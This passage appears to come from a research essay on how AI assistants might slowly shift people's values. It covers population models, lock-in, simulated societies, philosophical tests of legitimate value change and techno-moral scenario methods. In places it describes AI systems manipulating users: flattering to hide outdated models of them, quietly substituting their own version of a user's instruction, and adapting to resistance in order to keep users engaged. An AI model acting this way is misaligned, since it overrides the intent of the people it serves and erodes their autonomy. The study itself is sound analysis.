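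People who don't use the system are even harder to study. Röttger and colleagues could assign readers to texts, but the woman's friends are affected over years, through all their correspondence. If researchers gave agents to a random half of the people in a town, the other half would receive letters from those agents and might change too. If both halves changed equally, the experiment would show no effect. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole towns or separate circles of friends, but each town or circle then counts as little more than one observation, so a study needs many of them.

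Finally, these experiments recorded what people wrote and how they answered questions, which may not match how they act. A woman might rate friendship 6 out of 6 before she gets an agent and 6 again six years later, while the time she spends with her friends falls from five hours a week to one. Another woman might rate it lower than before and still drive across the country when a friend's father dies.

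## Whether small shifts add up over decades

A ten-minute talk with a chatbot shifted people's stated priorities only until the next task, but someone with an agent may use it every day for decades. Whether small shifts add up depends on how much of each shift remains when the next one comes. Suppose an agent nudges a man 0.01 units towards some value every week. If none of the shift fades, he moves 5.2 units in ten years. If he loses 1% of the accumulated shift each week, he never moves more than 1 unit, because at that point he loses as much each week as he gains. If he loses 10% a week, the limit is 0.1 units.

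How quickly a shift in values fades matters as much as how large it is, and none of the experiments on people measured this for shifts caused by agents. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* cites longitudinal studies in which people's values stayed fairly stable. This may be because people's values usually return to where they were, or because the people studied were under little pressure to change.

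### What makes a shift last

Friends and family help pull people back to their earlier values. If a man starts to care less about visiting relatives, his sister will complain and his cousins will keep inviting him. If the same agent has also nudged his sister and cousins the same way, nobody complains, and each person keeps more of the shift than if the agent had nudged that person alone.

Institutions can preserve a value after its original cause has gone. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that institutions and values help each other persist, and points to differences in values that go back to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. The plough's small but lasting effect on ideas about women seems to fit this pattern. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), religious practices and political institutions also survive for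 centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. The scheduling agents' habit of instant replies could become entrenched once offices expect it of every newcomer.

Values can also spread because the groups that hold them outcompete others. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, looked for effects that would last a hundred years or more. They argue that competition has so far shaped the future more than deliberate attempts to shape it. Japan, for example, largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated social order for over 200 years. After 1853 it readopted guns and other Western customs to fend off colonisation, even though this went against its elite's values.

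AI could weaken competitive pressure by helping rivals make credible commitments and avoid arms races. But it could also put those who refuse to automate their decisions at a disadvantage. For example, one insurer might let AI agents handle complaints while another believes customers deserve an apology from a person. If the first is cheaper and drives the second out of business, personal apologies become less common even though nobody at either firm has changed their mind.

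Clarke and Whittlestone also explain why some early influences may not matter in the long run. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. Similarly, an AI that helped people reason about ethics might only lead them sooner to conclusions they would have reached anyway. The timing could still matter if the help came before an irreversible decision, such as one about global institutions. Their survey collects arguments rather than measurements, so it identifies ways lasting change could happen but doesn't show how likely they are.

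### A model of users and assistants changing together

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, proposed that AI developers should treat people's preferences as changing as they interact with AI, and try to govern that change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, extends the idea from single users to whole populations. In its usual simulation, 1,000 people each have a personal assistant, and 60 numbers describe each person's values. Forty of these numbers concern the whole society, and the other 20 matter only within the person's own group.

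For example, a man may work in a trade where jobs once lasted for life but now rarely do. Loyalty to an employer used to serve him well, but it helps him a little less every year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | what the user values now | |
| *M* | the assistant's estimate of *V* (the user model) | |
| *E* | the value that would serve him best in present conditions | |
| *v* | how far *E* moves at each step | 0.002 |
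| α | how strongly the assistant pulls *V* towards *M* | 0.1 |
| λ | how fast the assistant updates *M* | 0.1 |
| *w* | how fast the user learns from experience, which moves *V* towards *E* | 0.05 |

The assistant updates *M* as in the earlier equations, closing a share λ of its distance from *V* at each step. The user's own learning is new. His friends also pull him towards their average, and he explores a little at random, but without those two influences his values change at each step by

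change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*).

If *E* moves steadily, *V* and *M* end up moving at the same speed, each some distance behind it. For *M* to move by *v* at every step, λ times its distance from *V* must equal *v*, so the assistant's estimate trails the man by *v*/λ. The assistant therefore pulls him back by α*v*/λ at each step. To go on moving by *v* regardless, he has to learn enough to cover both amounts, *v* + α*v*/λ. His learning supplies *w* times his distance from *E*, and so that distance is

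lag = (*v* + α*v*/λ) / *w* = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

With *v* = 0.002 and *w* = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Influence α | Updating λ | Gap between *V* and *M* | Lag behind *E* | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 40 |

Even without an assistant, the man lags a little behind *E* because learning takes time. At α = 0.5, the assistant pulls him back by 0.01 at each step, five times as far as *E* moves. Updating the assistant's picture of him faster removes most of this extra lag, because a recent picture is close to how he is now.

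In this basic form of the model, the assistant's influence adds up to a fixed delay, however long the process goes on. How serious the delay is depends on the length of a step, which the model does not specify. The strongest assistant in the table delays the man by about three months if a step is a day, and by more than eight years if it is a month.

He would probably not notice, because he is in a trust trap. In the model, he uses his assistant with probability exp(−5(*V* − *M*)²). When λ = 0.1, the gap between *V* and *M* is 0.02 for any α, so he uses the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether he is 40 steps behind or 120.

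### Shocks, flattery and groups

One set of simulations modelled a sudden change in conditions by making *E* jump by 0.8 in a random direction. Recovery time was the number of steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Utility depends on how well people's values and their assistants' estimates fit *E*. Recovery took longer when assistants had more influence, and much longer where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In another test, *E* jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. A population with α = 0.1 did badly at first but recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

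Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped and connect the result to value lock-in, but they prove that the effects of any single shock die away in their basic model. If we solve the equations for one jump in *E*, with the default λ and *w*, the user covers half the distance to the new *E* in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 at α = 0.1 and 80 at α = 0.5. At the end of a run like the harsher test, 120 steps after the jump, the user with α = 0.5 would still have more than a third of the distance left, so he looks trapped partly because the run was short.

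A flattering assistant may hide how outdated its picture of the user is. The model represents this with a number *s* between 0 and 1, which shrinks the mismatch the user perceives. If *V* and *M* are 0.5 apart, he will use an honest assistant 29% of the time and one with *s* = 0.8 about 78% of the time. He therefore leaves more of his affairs to a system that acts on values he no longer holds. In the basic equations, the assistant's influence, α, does not depend on how often he uses it, so flattery can make him worse off without further slowing the change in his values. If the model linked influence to use, as it probably should, flattery would do more harm.

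Suppose the best values for two groups lie at +1 and −1, perhaps because a port and a farming village need different attitudes to strangers. If friendships between the groups influence values as strongly as experience does, the groups settle at +0.33 and −0.33, too close together to suit either. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme case normative mode collapse. Personal assistants don't cause it, though. When *E* is constant, each assistant eventually matches its user's values and no longer shifts them.

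Assistants do bring the groups together if they also carry values that their developer chose. Suppose those values lie at 0 and affect the assistant's estimate as strongly as the user's values do. With α = 0.1, two groups that have no contact settle at +0.5 and −0.5, and groups with the friendships described above settle at +0.25 and −0.25. Assistants may also learn from one another's output. If they do so much faster than they learn from their users, their values converge with each other but continue to differ from those of the people they serve.

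If outdated assistants hold back 10% of people in a network with random links, the network as a whole follows *E* about 10% less well. The loss is much larger if a few people have most of the links and are among the 10% held back.

Small influences add up most clearly when conditions respond to what people value, as laws and customs do. Let κ be how strongly *E* follows the population's average values. The whole society then moves at

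speed = *v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)).

With κ = 0.05 and the other parameters at their defaults, the speed is *v*/2 without assistants, *v*/3 at α = 0.1 and *v*/7 at α = 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, outside pressure alone would move conditions by 2 units, but they move by 1, 0.67 and 0.29 units respectively. Here the assistants reduce the speed itself, so the distance between a society with them and a society without them keeps growing.

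### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, an assistant can only pull a person towards her own past values, so it fits the woman who handed over her letters poorly. Under its equations, an assistant that had watched her write to friends for years would keep her attached to letter-writing for longer, whereas the worry was that she would stop caring about it. New values can't appear either, because the researchers fix the 60 scales at the start. Adding a developer's values lets assistants pull people towards positions they have never held, but only on the same scales.

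The model also assumes that *E* determines which values are best. Suppose a country gradually comes to accept the torture of prisoners, and people who accept it do better there. In the model, *E* has moved, and an assistant that reminds its user of his earlier views causes maladaptation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful drift from useful drift, and that staying anchored to the past might protect people from some catastrophes. Their proof that stronger influence always reduces utility therefore depends on the assumption that people ought to adapt to changes in *E*.

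Finally, nobody has estimated α from data. There is some evidence about another part of the model, the assistant's outdated picture of the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examined public reports and controlled interaction histories in which this picture conflicted with the user's current instruction. Some assistants used the history as a reason to contest or redirect the instruction. When an assistant substituted its own version, people still completed the task, but what they sent was less faithful to their request. When it resisted openly, they completed fewer tasks, but what they sent was faithful. This shows that an outdated picture of a person can affect what gets done on their behalf, but it doesn't show that their values move towards that picture.

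### When many people consult one model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop between a shared model and its many users. Each user estimates some quantity from her experience, and the model combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her estimate, so she counts that estimate twice and becomes more confident in it. The model then learns her more confident estimate and passes it on to the other users.

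Whether this does lasting harm depends on the number of users multiplied by how much the model trusts each user and how much each user trusts the model. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, the group never does, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, the product is 0.81 if trust in each direction is 0.09, and 1.21 if it is 0.11. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so the product could stay below 1 even for a model with millions of users.

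This result concerns beliefs about a quantity with a correct answer. A town that comes to share one view of friendship has not necessarily made a mistake. But the double-counting could still make people equally overconfident that everyone agrees with them.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT, held through a site that gave access to it. They reasoned that the variety of concepts in users' messages should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a new version of the model arrived. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but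 only two of the effects were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. People might have found different uses for each version. The topics people ask a chatbot about are also an imperfect measure of their values, since someone who stops asking about religion may be as devout as ever.

### Forecasting with simulated societies

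Equations leave out nearly everything that people say to one another, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest using theirs to choose scenarios for richer simulations in which language models play the people. Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with 100 characters who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the characters ended up close together near one extreme. Real people might do the same, or language models may defer to authorities more readily than people do.

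*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* gives a strong reason to check what the characters are like before anything happens to them. Each of its 1,238 characters had the background of a real respondent to the World Values Survey and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Pairs of characters from different cultures discussed topics such as the retirement age, and each character carried a summary of past conversations into the next one.

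Few characters drifted, but most did not clearly express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. Only 44.2% of the characters played by GPT-4o did. The same was true of 44.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1% with Gemma, a small open model. Another language model made these judgments, and the researchers treat the percentages as approximate.

The errors produced a net shift across the population. The share of characters with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% in the assigned population to 13.0% by the end with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma. The share who were both traditional and concerned with survival rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%.

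Someone who simulated a town to study the effects of letter-writing agents could easily blame the agents for a drop in moderates from 20% of the town to 7% that would have happened without them. She could run the same town without agents for comparison, but this is a fair test only if the language model distorts both runs equally. In this study, characters with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values. If the agents in her town made people argue more, they might also change the distortion.

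In a smaller test with 82 characters, the researchers removed all the demographic details and left only the assigned values. GPT-4o then played 71% of the characters faithfully and Gemini 68.3%, a large improvement. But forecasters usually need the demographic details, because they want to know how an agent would affect the old, the poor or the devout.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in means that a set of values has become very hard to revise. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a more precise definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Their values can still change within that set.

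Rulers have so far been unable to make their values permanent because they die, they can't fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind drift away from their aims. Advanced AI might remove all three obstacles. Forethought describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely by training an AI system to understand and enforce it, giving that system control of the police and the army, and storing copies of the system in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, in their own bodies or as digital copies, or design successors who agreed with them.

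Forethought does not think any of this is certain, but it expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a judgement, not the output of a model.

*ProgressGym* (2024) describes a less deliberate route to lock-in. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has worked against lock-in in the past. But training AI on people's current preferences also trains it on their moral blind spots. A model trained this way in 1750, for example, would presumably have presented slavery as normal. The AI may then pass these blind spots back to its users.

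The main argument on the other side comes from history. Civilisations have always been changing, and hardly any attempt to fix a society's values for good has worked. Forethought replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, yet always comes to rest. This comparison assumes that societies also have a stable state to settle into. Someone who replied to Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* thought that the ability to modify oneself and design new beings would make values less stable. This seems at least as plausible, since a person who can rewrite her preferences to make them permanent can also rewrite them on a whim.

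In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the philosopher William MacAskill, who popularised the term "value lock-in", treats two different processes as one. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the second, nobody is in charge, but competition in a stable environment eventually makes the fittest values the most common. The second process is more relevant to the unintended effects of autonomous agents, because a takeover requires somebody who wants to entrench his values and competition does not. The insurer that drops personal apologies is a small example of such competition.

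The co-evolution model and the usage data suggest that moral change could slow or the range of views could narrow. That is a much weaker claim than global lock-in, which neither comes close to showing. But even a temporary delay in moral change can be terrible. If personal assistants had existed in the nineteenth century and had delayed the abolition of slavery by twenty years, millions of people would have spent those years enslaved.

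## When a change in someone's values is objectionable

Almost everyone now agrees that delaying the abolition of slavery would have been terrible, but they judge this by values that abolition helped to spread. The same difficulty arises for a single person. We normally judge whether something has been good for someone by what she cares about. If what she cares about has changed, we need to know whether to use her old values or her new ones.

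Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed judging the change by the person's earlier values, by her later values, by what she would endorse on reflection, or by the process that produced it. Three invented cases help to compare these answers:

- Martin spent most evenings with friends until, at 40, he got an assistant that remembers everything he tells it and never gets tired. Three years later he prefers its company. He has turned down so many invitations that his friends no longer ask, and he says he is happier than before.
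- Ruth used to be short with strangers and thought of this as honesty. Her agent handles her complaints and deliveries, drafts polite replies, and tells her when the person at the other end is new to the job. After two years she is patient with strangers even when the agent is switched off.
- Leo has had agents around him since he was three. They answered his questions and settled quarrels with his sister. At eighteen, he sees no reason to take a problem to a person when an agent is available.

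Many people would probably be uneasy about Martin, pleased about Ruth and unsure about Leo. These reactions could be mistaken, but anyone who proposes a standard that conflicts with them should give a reason.

### Earlier values

On the first answer, a change is objectionable if the person would have rejected it beforehand. By this standard, Martin's change is objectionable because it would have dismayed him at 40. This answer assumes that people have authority over their own lives, and that Martin's values at 40 are a better guide to what he wants than his values at 43, because the assistant had not yet influenced him.

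But the younger Ruth would have objected too, since she was proud of being blunt. By the same reasoning, a slaveholder who comes to reject slavery has undergone an objectionable change. The reasoning can't be applied to Leo, because at three he had no views about whom to consult.

Serving someone's earlier values can also make them miserable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Earlier values have a stronger claim when someone has deliberately bound herself to them. In another of the paper's examples, a woman asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders fast food. Martin made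 no such request about his friends, so his earlier values don't have that stronger claim.

### Later values

The second answer is that the person should judge the change afterwards. She has experienced life before and after it, and she has to live with the result. By this standard, none of the changes in Martin, Ruth and Leo is objectionable, since all three are content.

But an influence can produce the very approval that, on this answer, justifies it. In a third example from the same paper, a system can show a man conspiracy theories he does not want to see. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates each later exposure at +100, so the total is positive from the third round on. Scoring each round by the person's values at the time favours changing him, as it did with the agent that narrowed a woman's tastes.

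Governments face a version of this problem when they nudge people, which means presenting a choice in a way that favours one option without removing the others. One test of a nudge is whether the people it affects approve of it. As Pettigrew recounts in *Nudging for changing selves*, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. A manipulator would then pass the test more easily by changing people's values more thoroughly, because people who kept more of their old values would be more likely to object.

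### Weighing one self against another

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. His charming minions assure you that the choice is easy. But they are already vampires, so their approval has the same weakness as Martin's contentment.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this otherwise. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what you care about. If an experience is both, you cannot work out beforehand how much you will value your new life. Paul suggests that you can still decide whether you want to discover who you would become.

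Martin never faced a decision like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love often transforms people gradually, and that neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee together is transformative by itself. An evening with an assistant is just as minor, so Martin had no particular evening on which to ask himself whether he wanted to become someone else. Paul's advice also concerns a person's own choices. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) lists as a further question whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have such an experience, or to try to prevent it.

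After trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child, Richard Pettigrew wrote a book on choices that may change the chooser's values. He summarises its main idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*: he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and evaluate each possible life by a weighted average of how those selves value it.

Suppose that Martin would rate a life with his friends at 7 throughout. His earlier selves rate the life with the assistant at 2, and his later selves rate it at 10. If the earlier selves have a combined weight of *w*, that life scores

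2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*,

which is more than 7 whenever *w* is below 0.375. Say that he lives to 80, that his values change at 43, and that every year counts equally. Counting from 18, his earlier selves have 25 years out of 62, and the life with the assistant scores 6.8. Counting only from 40, when he got the assistant, they have 3 years out of 40, and it scores 9.4. The verdict depends on whether the years before the assistant count.

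Pettigrew's proposal usefully makes this disagreement explicit, but it requires Martin at 30 and Martin at 60 to rate lives on a common scale, and it is hard to check whether they do. If the weights given to each self are fixed, a system could also outweigh a person's earlier selves by making the later ones extremely easy to please.

A stricter way of combining selves gives each one a veto. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls an influence unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about is at least as well off, by its own values, as it would be without the system. Martin's change fails this test, but so does Ruth's, because the blunt Ruth objects. The paper acknowledges that in many situations a system could pass only by doing nothing.

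### Reflection and meta-preferences

Another answer is that a change is acceptable if the person would endorse it after careful reflection. This assumes that people can step back from what they currently want, and that their considered judgement has more authority than a passing wish.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, where someone enjoys a film but wishes that she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his taste. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject a blanket ban on recommenders changing preferences. They argue that telling a welcome change from an unwelcome one requires knowing the user's meta-preferences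 as well as what caused the change.

If Martin enjoys his assistant's company but wishes he still preferred his friends, then his values have changed for the worse by his own standard. Ruth's pride in her bluntness was a meta-preference against patience, so whether her change is objectionable depends on what she would think if she knew more. If she learned that many of the people she had snapped at were afraid of losing their jobs, she would plausibly be glad to have changed.

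Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing the conditions for ideal reflection already expresses a meta-preference. Philosophers often choose full information, plenty of time and no pressure, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge at emotional moments rather than calm ones. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who vaguely wishes he liked opera, but strongly wants to leave at the interval, may be right to leave.

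Meta-preferences, or what a person wants to want, are more stable than preferences, but they can change too, for instance through chronic illness. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her apparent approval.

Leo's case is harder still, because he may think that careful reflection means asking three agents the same question and comparing their answers. If he reflected that way, he would probably endorse his reliance on agents, but a year among people who rarely used them might lead him to reject it. To decide which of these counts as good reflection, we would need a standard other than his own.

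### The process of change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, looks at how a change in someone's values came about instead of whether its result is good. She calls a change legitimate or illegitimate by analogy with political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns procedure, so an election can be legitimate even if the wrong candidate wins.

Her argument begins with people who come to love jazz. One man falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. He acts on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a value he can't yet fully see. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people would object to the cult's methods but not to the man's weeks of listening. Since both people end up loving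 jazz, the objection must be to how the woman came to love it.

Ammann suggests that the legitimacy of a change depends most on how far the person determined the process herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. The man had both kinds of control, while the woman in the cult had very little of either. A third person comes to love jazz because a recommender keeps supplying videos about it. Nobody coerces this viewer, but the viewer does not seek out jazz either. The recommender also serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive watching. Ammann regards this case as only partly legitimate, and she offers her account as a starting point rather than a complete theory.

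Looking at the process also helps explain why people can judge two cases differently when the ratings are the same. The ratings of −100 and +100 for the man and the conspiracy theories could also describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that ratings like these may not be enough to identify the right standard, since people's intuitions change with the story behind the ratings.

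Ruth's change does fairly well by Ammann's standard. She didn't begin it, but she read the drafts, saw the reasons for them and could have told the agent to stop. If the agent had instead secretly rewritten strangers' messages to make them sound nicer, she might have become just as patient, but by an illegitimate process. Franklin and colleagues similarly accept learning and deliberately shaping one's own character as ways for preferences to change, but not manipulation or induced addiction. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

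Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. This would help with foreseen effects, but Martin's assistant could not have warned him of a change nobody had anticipated.

Martin's control also weakened over time. In the first month he could easily have gone back to his friends, but by the third year they had stopped calling. More fundamentally, he can still put the assistant away on any evening but no longer wants to. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. Martin's change was legitimate if being able to stop is enough, but probably not if he must also have been likely to notice the change while he still cared about preventing it. The second standard seems better, because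 the ability to correct a change is of little use to someone who no longer wants to correct it.

Some worthwhile changes can't be reversed. A novice who takes lifelong vows may want them to be hard to break, and we shouldn't call her change illegitimate just because they are. Ammann also accepts a drawback of her standard, which is that pressing a button to make everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate if people couldn't back out.

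Leo is the hardest case for a process view, because small children do not determine their own values. Parents and teachers determine many of those values for them, and nobody thinks this is always wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by everyone with a stake in them, because people's preferences change too much to be its target. We expect a good teacher to influence children but also to leave them able to disagree with her. By that standard, Leo's upbringing was acceptable if he learned to question his agents and knew people who lived differently, and objectionable if he had no real chance to do either.

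Ammann thinks preventing legitimate change is also wrong. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that, since people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, they should keep the freedom to change their minds. She also uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that explicit measures of a value can narrow people's attention to what they measure. For example, teachers at a school that relies on grades may gradually stop noticing curiosity. An agent that chose Martin's hobbies to fit his existing values might likewise never suggest one he would have to learn to love.

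### Changes that pass one by one

A society's values can change even if nobody in it has undergone an objectionable change. Suppose that everyone in a town keeps five evenings a week free for other people, and that all but one woman later cut this to two after thinking about it carefully. She has not changed, but on any of her free evenings, the chance that a given friend is also free has fallen from five in seven to two in seven.

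The philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed several ways in which a society's values can change. According to Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025), these include people acquiring or abandoning a value and its redistribution within society. A value can also fade without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold it die and people who grew up like Leo take their place.

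Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, describes morality as a force field in which values compete. Technology can change how strongly a value influences people, or how many people it influences. The relative strength of two values becomes clear only when somebody has to choose between them. A father may not know whether he cares more about his daughter's happiness or his family's standing until he can't have both. If agents arranged people's lives so that such conflicts were rare, a town's priorities could change a lot before anyone noticed.

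Nobody seems entitled to have their neighbours keep their old values. The woman with five free evenings has lost something, but none of her friends has wronged her. She could still object to how the town changed if nobody could notice or discuss the overall result. Ammann's question about whether a person can correct her course also applies to a town, and if everybody's values have shifted in the same direction, few people there would want to correct it.

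### Moral progress and moral resilience

All this may seem too suspicious of change. Swierstra thinks that many people welcome technological innovation but are conservative about morality. Promoters of a new technology claim that it will serve existing values, and critics claim that it threatens them. Both sides judge it by current morality, and neither considers that morality might improve. Philosophers have their own reasons for resisting the idea. According to Swierstra, Kant held that moral change was impossible because, if morality could change, people could rightly be condemned for doing what had been their duty the day before.

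Swierstra recommends moral resilience, an attitude that is "simultaneously robust and flexible". He accepts that technology burdens people when it unsettles a moral routine, since they find it harder to trust one another if they don't know which norms apply. But he also sees the disruption as an invitation to reflect, discuss and learn. Technology can make people aware of others whose interests they had ignored, as television did with hunger in distant countries. He expects the moral status of many animals to change if brain scans show that they react to fear and boredom as humans do. Shielding Ruth from her agent's influence to protect her values would have prevented an improvement of this kind.

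This is a good argument against treating every change as damage. But in Swierstra's account, moral learning begins when a routine stops working and people have to argue about what to do, as they did over the contraceptive pill. Neither Martin nor the woman with the letter-writing agent had such an argument. Martin's friends drifted away without a quarrel. Swierstra mentions a worry, which he traces to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, that people who are comfortable in their servitude are less likely to revolt, but he presents it as part of a mistaken picture in which either humans or machines must be in charge. The worry seems more serious for agents than for most earlier technologies, since an agent can remove the friction that would have started an argument.

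Swierstra also rejects the view that morality will simply adapt to whatever technology makes inevitable, because this leaves people no part in deciding what to value. His position is therefore closer to Ammann's than it first appears. A society that argues about its new habits and then keeps them has learned something, even if earlier generations would have been appalled. If it has merely got used to them, the change may still happen to be a good one, but the society has little reason to be confident that it is.

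### Whether intention matters

Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as deliberately changing someone else's preferences without permission. They don't think it has to be hidden, since people can know how they are being manipulated and still succumb. By this definition, nobody manipulated Martin if his assistant's maker only wanted to sell a pleasant product.

But Martin has lost his friends either way. Whether the change in his values is objectionable depends mostly on what happened to him and how much control he had over it. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what the maker knew, what it could have found out and what it did next. A firm that predicted the effect and sold the assistant anyway is more to blame than one that never looked, and a firm that could not have known is not to blame for the initial harm.

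Intention also makes some difference to the victim. Someone who sets out to change Martin's values treats him as a means to an end, which wrongs him even if the attempt fails. A manipulator will also try something else when Martin resists, whereas an accidental influence usually doesn't change in response. But if training rewards an autonomous agent for keeping Martin in conversation, it may adapt to his resistance much as a manipulator would, even though nobody at the firm wanted to separate him from his friends.

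An effect also stops being unforeseen once the maker learns of it. Suppose the firm surveys its customers in the third year and finds thousands like Martin. It may not be to blame for what has already happened to them, but if it changes nothing, it will share the blame for what happens to customers who sign up in the fourth year.

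## Detecting value shifts before and after release

A customer survey in the third year would reveal what happened to Martin only if somebody had asked him about his friends in the first year. To know to ask that question, the firm would have needed some idea before release of what its assistant might change.

### Soft impacts

Before a product goes on sale, firms and regulators already check for effects such as fires, poisoning and pollution. Swierstra calls these hard impacts because people can quantify them, agree that they are harmful and trace them directly to the technology. An impact is soft to the extent that it fails these tests, and Martin's case fails all three. His loss is hard to quantify, he says he is happier, and he turned down the invitations himself.

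Swierstra argues that engineers and policymakers accept responsibility for hard impacts but dismiss soft ones as vague or private, so nobody has the job of looking for them. But which impacts count as hard can change. People once regarded "unnatural" products as plainly harmful and paid little attention to sustainability, whereas engineers now take sustainability seriously and rarely worry about naturalness. An agent's effect on friendship could also become a hard impact if people agreed on how to measure it and what would count as harm.

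### Writing a techno-moral scenario

A techno-moral scenario is a story about how a technology and a society's morals might change each other. Swierstra thinks stories suit soft impacts because these impacts are gradual changes in practices, such as nursing or raising children, rather than single events with a probability. He worked on the method with Boenink and Stemerding, using an imagined pill against obesity. *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* argues that ordinary scenarios are inadequate because they tend to treat moral questions haphazardly, leave out disputes and assume that moral beliefs will stay as they are.

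Swierstra and Keulartz, in *Obesity in 2020*, imagined how genomics, the study of whole sets of genes, might change attitudes to body weight. Their procedure would work for a letter-writing agent too:

1. Describe the present practice and the moral views around it. Swierstra and Keulartz began with three camps, which blamed obesity on the individual, the environment or the body. For letters, one would ask who writes them, how late a condolence may arrive and what people apologise for.
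2. Separate trends from drivers. Trends are highly probable and appear in every scenario. Drivers are uncertain, and each scenario assumes a different outcome for them. The spread of agents might be a trend, and whether recipients can recognise an agent's letter might be a driver.
3. Answer five questions for each scenario. What does the technology make possible or impossible? What new rights and duties arise? Who becomes responsible for what? Who benefits, who pays, and how do people justify this? How do people's identities and ideas of a good life change?
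4. Work out who would resist the new morality, and with what arguments.
5. Tell the story from the point of view of people who take the new morality for granted.

A researcher would measure different things depending on whether recipients can recognise a letter written by an agent. If they can, people may start to treat a handwritten letter as a mark of close friendship and feel they owe one to only a few friends. Otherwise, recipients may come to distrust every warm letter.

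In the last step of one obesity scenario, the narrator considers excess weight "a matter of individual moral failure" and thinks only the weak hope for a pill. Swierstra and Keulartz don't endorse the narrator's view. They adopt what they call moral agnosticism so that present-day views don't limit what they can imagine. Swierstra warns against both moral presentism, which simply favours today's morals over future ones, and moral futurism, which does the reverse.

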